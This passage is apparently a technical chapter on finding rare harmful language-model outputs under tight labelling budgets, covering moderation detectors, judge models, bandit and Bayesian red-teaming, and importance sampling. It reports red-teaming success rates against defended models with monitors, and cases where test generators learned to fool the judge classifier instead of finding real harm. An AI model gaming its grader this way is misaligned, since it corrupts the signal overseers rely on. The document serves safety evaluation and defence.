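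Mullapudi and colleagues tested the method on 50 kinds of plant and animal, each making up about 0.01% to 0.26% of a collection. With 500 labels per category, it matched a network trained on every label. On 20 types of scene, each about 0.2% to 0.3% of another collection, it was still well behind full training after 1,000 labels. It did better than earlier methods for rare categories, though, especially when labels were few. Automatic labels worked only for negatives. When the program also labelled likely positives, many of those labels were wrong even at 98% confidence, and the classifiers got worse.

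To save computing time, the researchers trained ten categories together, so the network learned from more human labels than a team looking for a single category would have. They also chose the five starting images at random from the whole category. Real starting examples come from the cases that people happened to notice, so they are likely to resemble one another, and the search can then miss whole groups, as in the hate speech test.

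This method assumes that the remaining harmful items are similar enough to the known ones to rank highly. A different kind of harm could rank in the bottom half, which the program treats as harmless. The method also needs some harmful examples to start with, and random sampling finds them too slowly when harm is rare. Artificial examples or examples labelled by a language model could be used instead, though both would reflect the kinds of harm someone already knows to ask for.

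### Choosing a start for the example pool

In the pool of one million outputs, experts can use the keyword filter to find starting examples about chemistry with few labels. Because 15% of the outputs it flags are harmful, labelling about 33 of them would supply five examples on average. Experts could then use the method of Mullapudi and colleagues to look for the 30 harmful chemistry outputs that the filter missed. This would probably miss the 20 medical cases in the uncovered language. Experts could find those by searching, but only if they thought to search in that language.

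ODAL has a better chance of finding the medical cases. A random batch of 100 would probably contain nothing in that language, so all 400 outputs in that language should look new, provided that the embedding separates languages. If ODAL then selected a whole batch from those 400, about five would be harmful. Garbled text, computer code and other harmless oddities would also use up labels, so the team might need several batches to find that many. Four batches of 100 would leave more than half of the label budget for the classifier that follows.

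## Finding rare harmful text in production traffic

Companies that run language models have the same cold-start problem with harmful text that card companies have with fraud. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is one of the first detailed accounts of how a language-model developer handles it. The paper describes OpenAI's detector for production traffic, the text that real users send and receive. The detector covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

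In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% (about 1 in 2,500) included self-harm and 0.017% (about 1 in 5,900) included hateful threats. At those rates, if experts labeled 1,000 random prompts, they would find no self-harm 67% of the time and no hateful threats 84% of the time.

More recent figures are just as low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, the false alarms would double the count for psychosis and mania.

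### Starting from public and synthetic text

Markov and colleagues needed a first detector before they could search production traffic. They began with public datasets, but found few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write some. Each prompt gave a topic and a random set of details, such as the narrator, the kind of text and a word that had to appear. The published example prompt also bans the phrase "self-harm", which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by looking for that phrase alone. When a category was still short of examples after several rounds of labelling, they put known harmful texts into the prompt and asked for more like them.

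The researchers also used synthetic text to correct mistakes. An early detector classified "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a group of people or an object, so that the training data contained the same insult in both hateful and harmless sentences.

They then compared detectors trained on about 90,000 public examples, on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production examples. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarize precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1.

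| Category | Public text | With synthetic text | With production text too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic text improved detection of hate, which the templates were designed for, but hardly helped with self-harm and made the detector worse at graphic violence. Labelled production text helped much more, though it took 60,000 labels, which is 60 times the budget in the running example. In another test, the researchers added twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data and labelled it by assuming that GPT-3 had followed each prompt. These unchecked labels made the detector worse.

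A team can also make better use of public data without labelling anything. Public examples were mostly short passages from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while production prompts were much longer. Markov and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic, to tell the two sources apart from the detector's internal representation of each text. They trained the detector to classify harm while making the critic's job as hard as possible, by minimizing

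classification error + 0.01 × |average critic score on public text − average critic score on production text|,

with the critic always adjusted to make the difference as large as it can. This pushes the detector towards features that work in both places. With 100,000 unlabelled production texts and no production labels, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 and the graphic violence score from 0.165 to 0.453. Once the 60,000 production labels were available, it added only 0.011 for self-harm and slightly lowered the score for hate. It is therefore most useful during the cold start, when labels are scarcest.

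### Three selections from the same traffic

After the start, each round of labelling worked like this:

1. Draw a large random sample of production text, mask personal information, and score every item with the latest detector.
2. Select some items at random.
3. For each category, select some at random from the items that score above a threshold.
4. For each category, select some of the items with scores closest to 0.5.
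5. Combine the three selections and adjust the mix so that no one source of text dominates.
6. Have people label the result, retrain the detector, and return to step 1.

The random selection keeps part of the training set representative of real traffic, and it is the only one of the three that can pick text the detector scores as very unlikely to be harmful. The threshold selection resembles highest-risk querying, but it draws at random from everything above the threshold, which avoids filling the batch with near-copies of the most obvious cases. The third selection is ordinary uncertainty sampling.

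For step 5, Markov and colleagues grouped items by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. If one group had 10,000 items and another had 100, their shares of the batch would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. They changed the balance between the three selections over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement, but did not publish the proportions.

The researchers compared the whole procedure with random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the latest detector scored 500,000 production texts, and the researchers chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning fell into at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen randomly. The last column below is calculated from the random rates, assuming 6,000 labels in total.

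| Category | Random | Active learning | Enrichment | Random finds, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 |
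| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 |

Sexual content, the most common category, accounts for nearly two thirds of the harmful texts that active learning found, but the method also found more examples in rare categories. The same 6,000 labels yielded about 110 examples of self-harm instead of five, and about 40 hateful threats instead of two.

Active learning also improved the detectors. After three rounds, it had raised AUPRC more than random sampling had in every category, and Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories. They did not test the three selections separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. They also left out methods that seek variety, such as sampling from different clusters, because these would have taken too much computing.

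Training on so many selected examples caused a new kind of mistake. The detector sometimes classified the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training texts that contained it were hateful. To find such phrases, the researchers deleted words from each text one at a time until its harm score fell below 0.8, then looked at what remained. Texts shrank from 722 characters to 16 on average. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and people reviewed the rest by hand. Internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, also showed that the detector gave high hate scores to texts with a "#" sign, because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

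### Neighbouring ads with opposite labels

Krause and Chang's method for Google identifies uncertain cases by finding pairs of similar ads that a prompted language model has labelled differently, rather than by looking for scores near 0.5. It sends these pairs to experts, and if there are too many, it prioritizes those that cover more of the space of ads. It uses a random part of the experts' labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it. The rounds continue until the model's labels match the experts' as well as the experts' labels match each other, or until the model stops improving.

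When two ads are nearly the same but have opposite labels, either one label is wrong or a small difference between the ads matters, and the experts' answer is useful in both cases. Uncertainty sampling would miss such a pair when the model is confident about both labels. Two answers about a drug that differ by one digit in the dose would be an ideal pair if the model had labelled only one as harmful.

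Krause and Chang tested two models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The table gives each model's kappa with the experts after training on either crowd labels or the much smaller set of expert labels.

| Task | Model size | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
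| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did no better with expert labels, perhaps because it was too small to learn the distinction from either set of labels. Getting the same result from a few hundred labels as from 100,000 would still reduce the labeling work, but a kappa of 0.13 is close to chance. The larger model improved by 55% to 65% but remained well below the experts' agreement with each other.

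The labelling took more expert time than the number of training labels suggests. On the easier task, two experts rated each of roughly 400 training ads and 250 test ads. That makes about 1,300 judgements, more than the whole budget in the running example. Krause and Chang also found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above 0.8.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing pairs. The expert set had better labels than the crowd set and a higher share of positive ads (about 40%, compared with about 5%). A third model trained on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have helped separate these effects, but at a base rate below 1%, that set would have contained only a handful of positives.

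The method also depends on the first model flagging at least one output near the dangerous ones. Suppose the model labels all 400 outputs in the uncovered language as harmless. No pair there has opposite labels, so the experts never see any of the 20 dangerous answers. If the model flags even one of the 400, correctly or not, that output can form a pair with a neighbour labelled harmless, and the experts can then review the pair.

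### Language models as labellers

Since 2022, developers have used language models more for both searching and labelling. A judge model labels items as harmful or not in place of a person. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one that reads a written policy along with the text to classify, so a developer can change the policy without collecting new labels. OpenAI reports that this model reached an F1 of 0.83 on the public test set that Markov and colleagues released, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5, a general-purpose model. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

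Judge models are slow and expensive, so for self-harm and biology, OpenAI first uses a small classifier with high recall to pick out text on the subject, then uses a larger reasoning model to examine only that text. Harmful text that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

The older approach is still in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a training process that combines production data, active learning, expert labels and synthetic text. Compared with the 2022 paper, AUPRC on public test data rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for harassment and from 0.61 to 0.82 for graphic violence, but fell from 0.73 to 0.71 for hateful threats. The scores are only loosely comparable, because the newer system has 13 categories instead of eight and defines some of them differently.

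A weak judge model barely narrows a search for rare harms. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) tested several language models on 1,967 conversations from an online game, 287 of them unsafe. One of the better models had 71% recall and 32% precision, so it flagged about 26% of the safe conversations. For a rare harm, enrichment (how much more common the harm is among flagged conversations than in all traffic) is roughly recall divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.71/0.26, or less than 3. If 1 conversation in 2,500 were unsafe, experts would have to read about 900 flagged conversations to find an unsafe one.

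Stronger models can replace people for much of the routine labelling when harm is more common. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, looked for hostility towards immigrants in 277,902 German TikTok comments. One language model filtered out comments that weren't about immigration, and a second labelled the remaining 25,974 for $28. Three of the four types of classifier tested did better when trained on these labels than when trained on 3,800 crowd labels, which cost $316.

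Asking the model first whether a comment mentioned immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively produced better labels than asking a single question. Even so, crowd workers agreed with only 61% of the model's positive labels. Classifiers trained on model labels made 11% to 39% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A team that sends only uncertain items to experts would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors if it trained its classifier on model labels.

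Active learning did no better than random sampling in this test because the filter had already removed most of the non-hostile comments. The model classified about 22% of the remaining comments as hostile. If the filter discarded no hostile comments, it raised their share elevenfold, about as much as active learning did for harassment at OpenAI.

Hakimi and colleagues checked whether the filter had discarded relevant comments by running the second model on 500 of the discards, and it classified none as being about immigration. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of all discarded comments, or about 1,500, could still be relevant. That possible loss is not trivial compared with the 5,651 comments in the filtered pool that the second model labeled hostile. The check would also miss any relevant comment that both models misclassified.

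Google has combined language-model labels with a search that starts from known cases. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch ads that are harmless alone but offensive next to certain search queries. They linked ads with similar images or landing pages and spread the "offensive" label from human-labelled ads along those links. They then used the ads with the strongest labels to find borderline query-ad pairs. People labelled several thousand pairs to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one. In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous system.

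A third Google model judged that test, so the figure counts only the offences that model could detect. Kumar and colleagues gave it a different design from the model that produced the training labels, to reduce the chance that both would miss the same offences. They took training data both from ads shown to users and from ads that existing filters had rejected. Training only on the ads shown would leave out the offences that the filters already catch, and the model might let those through if it replaced the filters.

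### What enrichment leaves out

Enrichment is a good measure of how much expert time a selection method saves. But it can be high even when the method misses most of the harm. If experts label k items from a pool of N, then

share of all harmful items found = enrichment × k/N.

In OpenAI's experiment, k/N was 2,000/500,000, or 0.4%. An enrichment of 22.3 for hateful threats therefore means that experts labelled about 9% of the threats in each round's sample. The share was about 8% for self-harm and 4% for sexual content involving minors. Low shares are acceptable because the aim was to train a detector for eight categories, not to collect every example. But more than 90% of the harmful text in each category went unlabelled, and the enrichment figures don't show whether it resembled the text the experts saw.

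Two of OpenAI's three methods for choosing prompts to label rely on the current detector's scores, so they mostly find harm that resembles what the detector has already learned. Only about 5% of the training set was in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the detector on them. A harmful prompt in another language could easily score near zero, and then only random selection could find it. If each round labels 2,000 random prompts, a kind of harm that occurs once in 50,000 prompts would turn up in about one round in 25.

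A worse search can have higher enrichment. In the pool of one million outputs, labelling everything the keyword filter flags gives an enrichment of 750. Moving 60 of those labels to the language the filter doesn't cover lowers enrichment to 720 but makes it possible to find the dangerous medical advice.

The enrichment figure is also imprecise for the rarest harms, because the random sample in the denominator contains so few of them. OpenAI's 22.3 for hateful threats is based on about two examples found in the random sample. Two examples in 6,000 labels are compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.12%, so the true enrichment could be as low as 6 or well over 100. If the pool had the 0.017% rate that Markov and colleagues report for user prompts, the enrichment would be about 39.

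Scores for the finished detector can have the same blind spot. OpenAI's validation set had about 5,500 production texts, and Markov and colleagues don't say how they chose them. At the reported base rates, a random sample of that size would include about two examples of self-harm and one hateful threat, too few to measure AUPRC. If the researchers instead used a detector to find more harmful texts, the set would over-represent the harm that detectors recognize.

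A classifier's precision can improve greatly while the share of harmful content it misses remains unknown. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new detector for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers would therefore find nearly twice as many abusive images per image checked. But both tools could miss the same abusive images, and the estimate would be identical whether those were 1% or 50% of all the abusive images. Estimating that share requires labels on images that neither tool flags.

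Counting single items also misses some harm. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation. An expert who judges one prompt at a time could correctly label every message in such a conversation as harmless. Those labels would then lower the measured enrichment and train the detector to treat similar conversations as safe.

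## Red-teaming with a limited number of attempts and judgements

A search through production traffic can only find harm that users have already provoked. Red-teamers write their own inputs instead of searching a fixed pool, so they can test a model before release and keep revising a request until the model fails. Each attempt requires writing an input and judging the reply, so a team has to ration both attempts and judgements.

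### What a safer model does to the budget

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, measured how many attempts people need to make a model break its operator's instructions. They trained GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, to put those instructions ahead of conflicting ones from users. They then paid 127 people to try to make the model break them, revising their attempts as they went. Some faced the original model, some the trained one, and some the trained one with a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each reply. The last two columns below follow from the published success rates.

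| Version | Tasks in which testers succeeded | Success per attempt | Attempts per find | Finds in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2% | 1.5% | 67 | 15 |
| Trained | 11.7% | 0.4% | 250 | 4 |
| Trained, with monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 500 | 2 |

If experts had to judge every attempt, a budget of 1,000 labels would yield about 15 finds on the original model and two on the best-defended one. These figures may be optimistic. Dividing total attempts by the number of tasks in which testers succeeded gives about 90, 450 and 610 attempts per find. The published rates are probably averages over tasks, which would give a task solved on the second try as much weight as one abandoned after a hundred.

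Guo and colleagues needed no expert labels because they chose tasks that a short program could grade, such as whether a reply contained a banned word. No such program can recognize a dangerous dose, but a judge model can screen replies for harms like that before experts read them. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.2%, and the judge has 90% recall and flags 2% of harmless replies. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful replies and about 200 harmless ones, so experts read about 218 replies instead of 10,000. Attempts are then scarcer than expert labels, at least when people write the attempts. The results in the table took about 34,000 attempts, or roughly 270 per tester.

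Pay can steer those attempts towards difficult targets. For each version and type of task, the bounty was $30 per assigned tester, shared among those who succeeded. With the usual 17 testers, someone who was the only one to succeed earned $510, but only $30 if everyone did.

### Choosing the next test from earlier results

Bayesian optimization is a way of searching when every test is expensive. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, applied it to chatbots in an early study:

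1. Collect a large set of possible inputs and compute an embedding of each.
2. Test a random sample. A classifier scores each reply from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counts as offensive.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. For each untested input, this model predicts a score from the scores of similar inputs, along with an uncertainty that grows with distance from anything tested.
4. Test the inputs with the highest expected improvement, and return to step 3.

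The value of an input u is

L(u) = f(u) − λg(u),

where f is the score of the reply, g measures how much the wording of u overlaps with earlier successful inputs, and λ sets the importance of variety. The expected improvement is

E[max(L(u) − L⁺, 0)],

where L⁺ is a benchmark based on the best value so far. Because this average ignores how far an input falls short, an uncertain input can be a better choice than a fairly safe one. Suppose one input should beat the benchmark by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another should miss it by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected improvements are about 0.10 and 0.15, so the method tests the second.

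Lee and colleagues treat every positive f as 0 when calculating the benchmark. Otherwise, one extremely offensive reply would set a benchmark that few others could beat, and the search would look for the single worst reply instead of collecting many offensive ones.

Each method got 20,000 tests on BlenderBot-3B, an older chatbot. The table shows the share of tests that produced an offensive reply. "Input ranking" is an alternative that takes little compute. It uses the classifier to score the inputs themselves, then tests the most offensive ones.

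| Source of inputs | Random | Bayesian optimization | Input ranking | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the language model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Hostile conversations with chatbots | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

On the first set, Bayesian optimization had an enrichment of about 13. Input ranking did better than Bayesian optimization alone on the other three sets, and adding Bayesian optimization to it hardly helped on the last two. A team should therefore first try a ranking that takes few resources. Ranking is weaker when harmless-looking inputs cause the harm. After the researchers removed offensive inputs from the Bloom set, ranking found offensive replies in 3.1% of tests, and the combined method found them in 6.4%.

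The budget was 20 times the 1,000 labels in the running example. The same classifier guided the search and counted the successes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some successes may be false alarms, and suggest using a limited number of human judgements during the search.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, reduced the budget to 100 tests. Their Gaussian process starts from earlier evaluations, so it needs fewer new results. It picks the most uncertain inputs among those that could plausibly cause a failure (those whose predicted score plus a multiple of its uncertainty reaches a threshold). A language model then writes new tests based on them. The failure rate was about two to five times that of other ways of generating tests. However, the failures were wrong answers to reasoning and mathematics questions, which are easier to check than most harms. Past evaluations would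 also be less useful for a kind of harm that no earlier model had shown.

### Dividing attempts among categories

Bandit methods, named after slot machines, solve a simpler problem. They divide attempts among a list of categories, such as kinds of harm, without predicting the result of each input. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, use a common version called Thompson sampling:

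1. For each category, count the finds s and the misses m so far.
2. Draw a random success rate from the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + m), which is wide after a few attempts and narrow after many.
3. Multiply it by a score for how serious a failure in that category would be.
4. Make the next attempt in the category with the highest result, update its counts, and repeat.

Suppose a team has made 45 attempts and, for now, treats all finds as equally serious:

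| Category | Attempts | Finds | Average of the random draws | Chance of getting the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 20 | 2 | 14% | 51% |
| Fraud | 5 | 0 | 14% | 44% |
| Medical advice | 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |

Fraud has almost as good a chance as insults because five misses are weak evidence that the model is safe on fraud. If the team counts a failure found in medical advice as five times as serious as one found elsewhere, the chance for medical advice rises from 6% to about 47%.

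Another rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to the observed success rate:

score = s/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of attempts in the category, N is the total, and c is often √2. The scores in the example are 0.72 for insults, 1.23 for fraud and 0.62 for medical advice, so the next attempt goes to fraud.

UCB and Thompson sampling both struggle when finds are very rare. After 1,000 attempts spread evenly over ten categories, the UCB bonus is still 0.37 in each category. That is much larger than the 0.013 difference between success rates of 0.2% and 1.5%, so UCB would keep dividing attempts almost equally. Thompson sampling has too few finds to learn from. At a success rate of 0.2%, the 1,000 attempts would produce about two finds, leaving at least eight of the ten categories with none.

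Published tests mostly involve much more common failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks, and counted failures by comparing the agent's actions with the correct ones. They scored each method by the failures it found, weighted by seriousness. With 50 trials, a version of Thompson sampling that also used features of each task achieved 86% of the best possible score. A simpler rule that usually picked the task with the highest observed failure rate times seriousness achieved 82%, and dividing trials equally achieved 25%. But their figures imply that equal division found about 22 failures in 50 trials, so failures were common. The score also gives full credit each time the same task fails again, so it doesn't measure how many different problems a method found.

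*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used UCB, a bandit algorithm, to choose among ten test generators, with ten tries per request. Against GPT-4o, at least one try succeeded for 93% of requests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. On the first try alone, Red-Bandit succeeded for 30% of requests and the earlier method for 48%, partly because a bandit uses early attempts to explore. A judge model guided the choice of generator, but a separate check determined the reported success rates. It counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply was useless or harmless.

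Past success rates can also become outdated. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allowed five attempts per request and found that ranking attack methods by their earlier success rates was a strong starting point, but worked much less well after some defences were added. Learning from new outcomes recovered part of the loss.

A model may fail only occasionally on the same request, so teams also have to decide which requests to repeat. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used text and embeddings to rank prompts that had caused no failure in five replies. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the failures that later turned up in one model and 18.7% in another, about 2.5 and 1.9 times what a random tenth would contain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) divided repeats among prompts to measure a model's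 behaviour, and found a greedy rule slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling, which explores more. Both usually beat taking the prompts in turn.

### Repeated finds of one weakness

A method that rewards only success keeps returning to whatever works. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) studied test generators, which are language models trained to write inputs that cause harmful replies. Even a generator designed for variety tended to settle on one kind of harm. In the paper's examples, it produced a series of privacy requests with slightly different wording.

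Their remedy is to retrain the target model at intervals so that it refuses the tests that have already succeeded, then restart the generator from its original state. Those tests no longer earn a reward, so the generator has to find different ones. To compare the two methods, they trained one copy of the target on each method's successful tests and tested it with the other method. The new method's tests succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the older method's tests, while the older method's tests succeeded 0.07% of the time against the other copy. The new method took only 6% more computing, though a classifier judged all the replies and the target models were small. A team using this approach should rerun later successful tests on the original model, because retraining may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

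A team that doesn't control the target model can't retrain it, but can still divide its attempts by topic. Huang and colleagues do this with an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule that selects the topic of each new test. The team could also give less credit for repeat finds, as Nguyen and Garnett did with logarithmic scoring. The 2023 method's penalty for similar wording is less effective at preventing repeats, because two requests can share hardly any words and still expose the same weakness.

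Variety also matters when choosing what experts judge. In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) combined clustering with uncertainty sampling. They divided about 11,000 Reddit posts into clusters, and from each cluster a person labelled the posts the current classifier was least sure about. A language model wrote five variations of each labelled post, and the classifier learned from all of them before the next round. Red-teamers could choose replies for expert review in the same way, so that every cluster gets some labels, including those where the classifier is confidently wrong.

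After 100 human labels, this produced a training set of 600 texts, 30 of them from the rarest class, emergencies such as fires or crimes. Uncertainty sampling without clusters produced 24 such texts, random sampling produced 12, and a method that looks for a representative subset produced none. Five of every six texts were generated variations, so these counts come from only five, four, two and zero labelled posts, and chance could explain much of the difference. The best classifier's F1 was 0.715 with clustering and 0.660 with random sampling.

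### Test generators that exploit the judge

A generator trained on a judge model's verdicts can learn to elicit harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, instead of harmful ones. Suppose 0.2% of the target's replies are harmful, and the judge flags all of them but also flags 1% of harmless replies. In 10,000 attempts, the generator gets 20 rewards for real harm and about 100 for the judge's mistakes. Training then makes both kinds of input more common, but the inputs that trigger mistakes are about five times as common at the start.

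*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how this happened to Rainbow Teaming, an automated system from 2024. Its search found inputs that made the target produce unsafe replies, but also inputs that fooled the classifier judging the replies. The developers switched to a judge that compared replies with each other instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to fool.

Varying the grading instructions can also help prevent a generator from exploiting its grader. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that in early experiments, rewarding a generator through one automatic detector led to simpler tests and more exploitation of the detector. It reports no significant examples of exploitation with a judge model that used many different grading instructions. The final evaluation should also use a different judge from the one used in training, although two judges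 can share a blind spot.

The team can catch this problem by using a few of its expert labels during the search. Suppose experts check 20 randomly chosen finds after each round. If half the finds are false, they are almost certain to notice, and if a tenth are false, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one. But checking finds can't reveal harm that the judge misses. Those replies earn no reward, so training steers the generator away from them. Experts therefore also need to read some of the replies that the judge passed as harmless.

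### How instructions limit what testers find

Before any of these methods can divide up attempts, someone has to tell the testers what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from an open request to make the model behave badly to detailed lists of harms with definitions.

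They then tested how much such differences matter. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI agent wrote 100 tests from each version and ran each test on five models, for 22,500 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the replies, and 20,812 results were usable.

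| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm / narrower area / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

In 1,000 attempts, instructions with examples would produce about 217 successful attempts, compared with 144 without examples. Naming one specific harm in the instructions raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%, but lowered it for autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. Changing the area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

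The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for detail. Every rewritten version of an exercise's instructions kept its examples and definitions, so their effect could only be judged by comparing the five exercises, and other differences between the exercises could explain the gaps. The testers were AI agents, and people may respond differently. A stronger agent produced more finds but showed the same patterns.

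A higher success rate doesn't mean better coverage, either. Giving testers examples could raise the rate by encouraging them to imitate known weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that testers weren't asked to look for. If the instructions lead everyone to write in English, nobody will test for the dangerous medical answers in another language. A bandit can't correct this, because it only divides attempts among the categories on its list. Teams could vary the instructions across testers and reserve some attempts for an open-ended search for harms.

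## Estimating how often a language model produces a rare harmful output

Red-teaming can show that a model sometimes gives harmful replies, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs that make harm more likely. A team can measure the rate for a single request by sending it many times and counting the harmful replies. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the team needs tens of thousands of replies to see even a few harmful ones, and someone has to judge every reply.

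Importance sampling reduces this work by drawing replies from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues apply this method to whole replies from language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

### Correcting for a model that fails more often

Call the model under test the target, and let p(x) be the probability that it gives reply x to a fixed request. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The rate of harm is

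P = Σ p(x) h(x),

where the sum covers every possible reply. Let q(x) be the probability that the altered model gives the same reply. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

This is now an average over replies from the altered model. The team can therefore draw k replies x₁, …, x_k from that model and estimate the rate as

P̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

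The ratio w is the reply's weight. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 2,000 times as often as the target does, each copy of that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a find. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the target can. Computing the weights requires no labels. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each, so multiplying each model's probabilities for the tokens in a reply gives p(x) and q(x).

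Suppose the probability of a harmful reply is 0.0001 in the target model and 0.2 in the altered model, and all harmful replies have the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Then 500 draws from the altered model give about 100 harmful replies, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Its relative standard error is √((1 − 0.2)/(500 × 0.2)), or about 9%. The expected number of harmful replies in 500 draws from the target model is only 0.05, and reaching the same 9% error would take about 1.25 million draws from it.

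The best possible altered model follows from the variance of a single weighted draw, which is

Σ p(x)² h(x)/q(x) − P².

Setting q(x) = p(x)h(x)/P makes the variance zero. Every draw is then harmful and has a weight of exactly P, so one reply would be enough to estimate P. Nobody can build this model, because that requires knowing P and which replies are harmful. But the formula shows that a good altered model produces harmful replies often, with the different kinds of harmful reply in the same proportions as in the target model.

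### Keeping the weights stable

In practice the weights are unequal. The weight of a 200-token reply is the product of 200 ratios, so small differences compound. If the target gives each token a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A few such replies can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this problem is the effective number of finds, (Σw)²/Σw². For 100 finds with equal weights, it is 100. If one find has 50 times the weight of each of the others, it falls to about 8.5.

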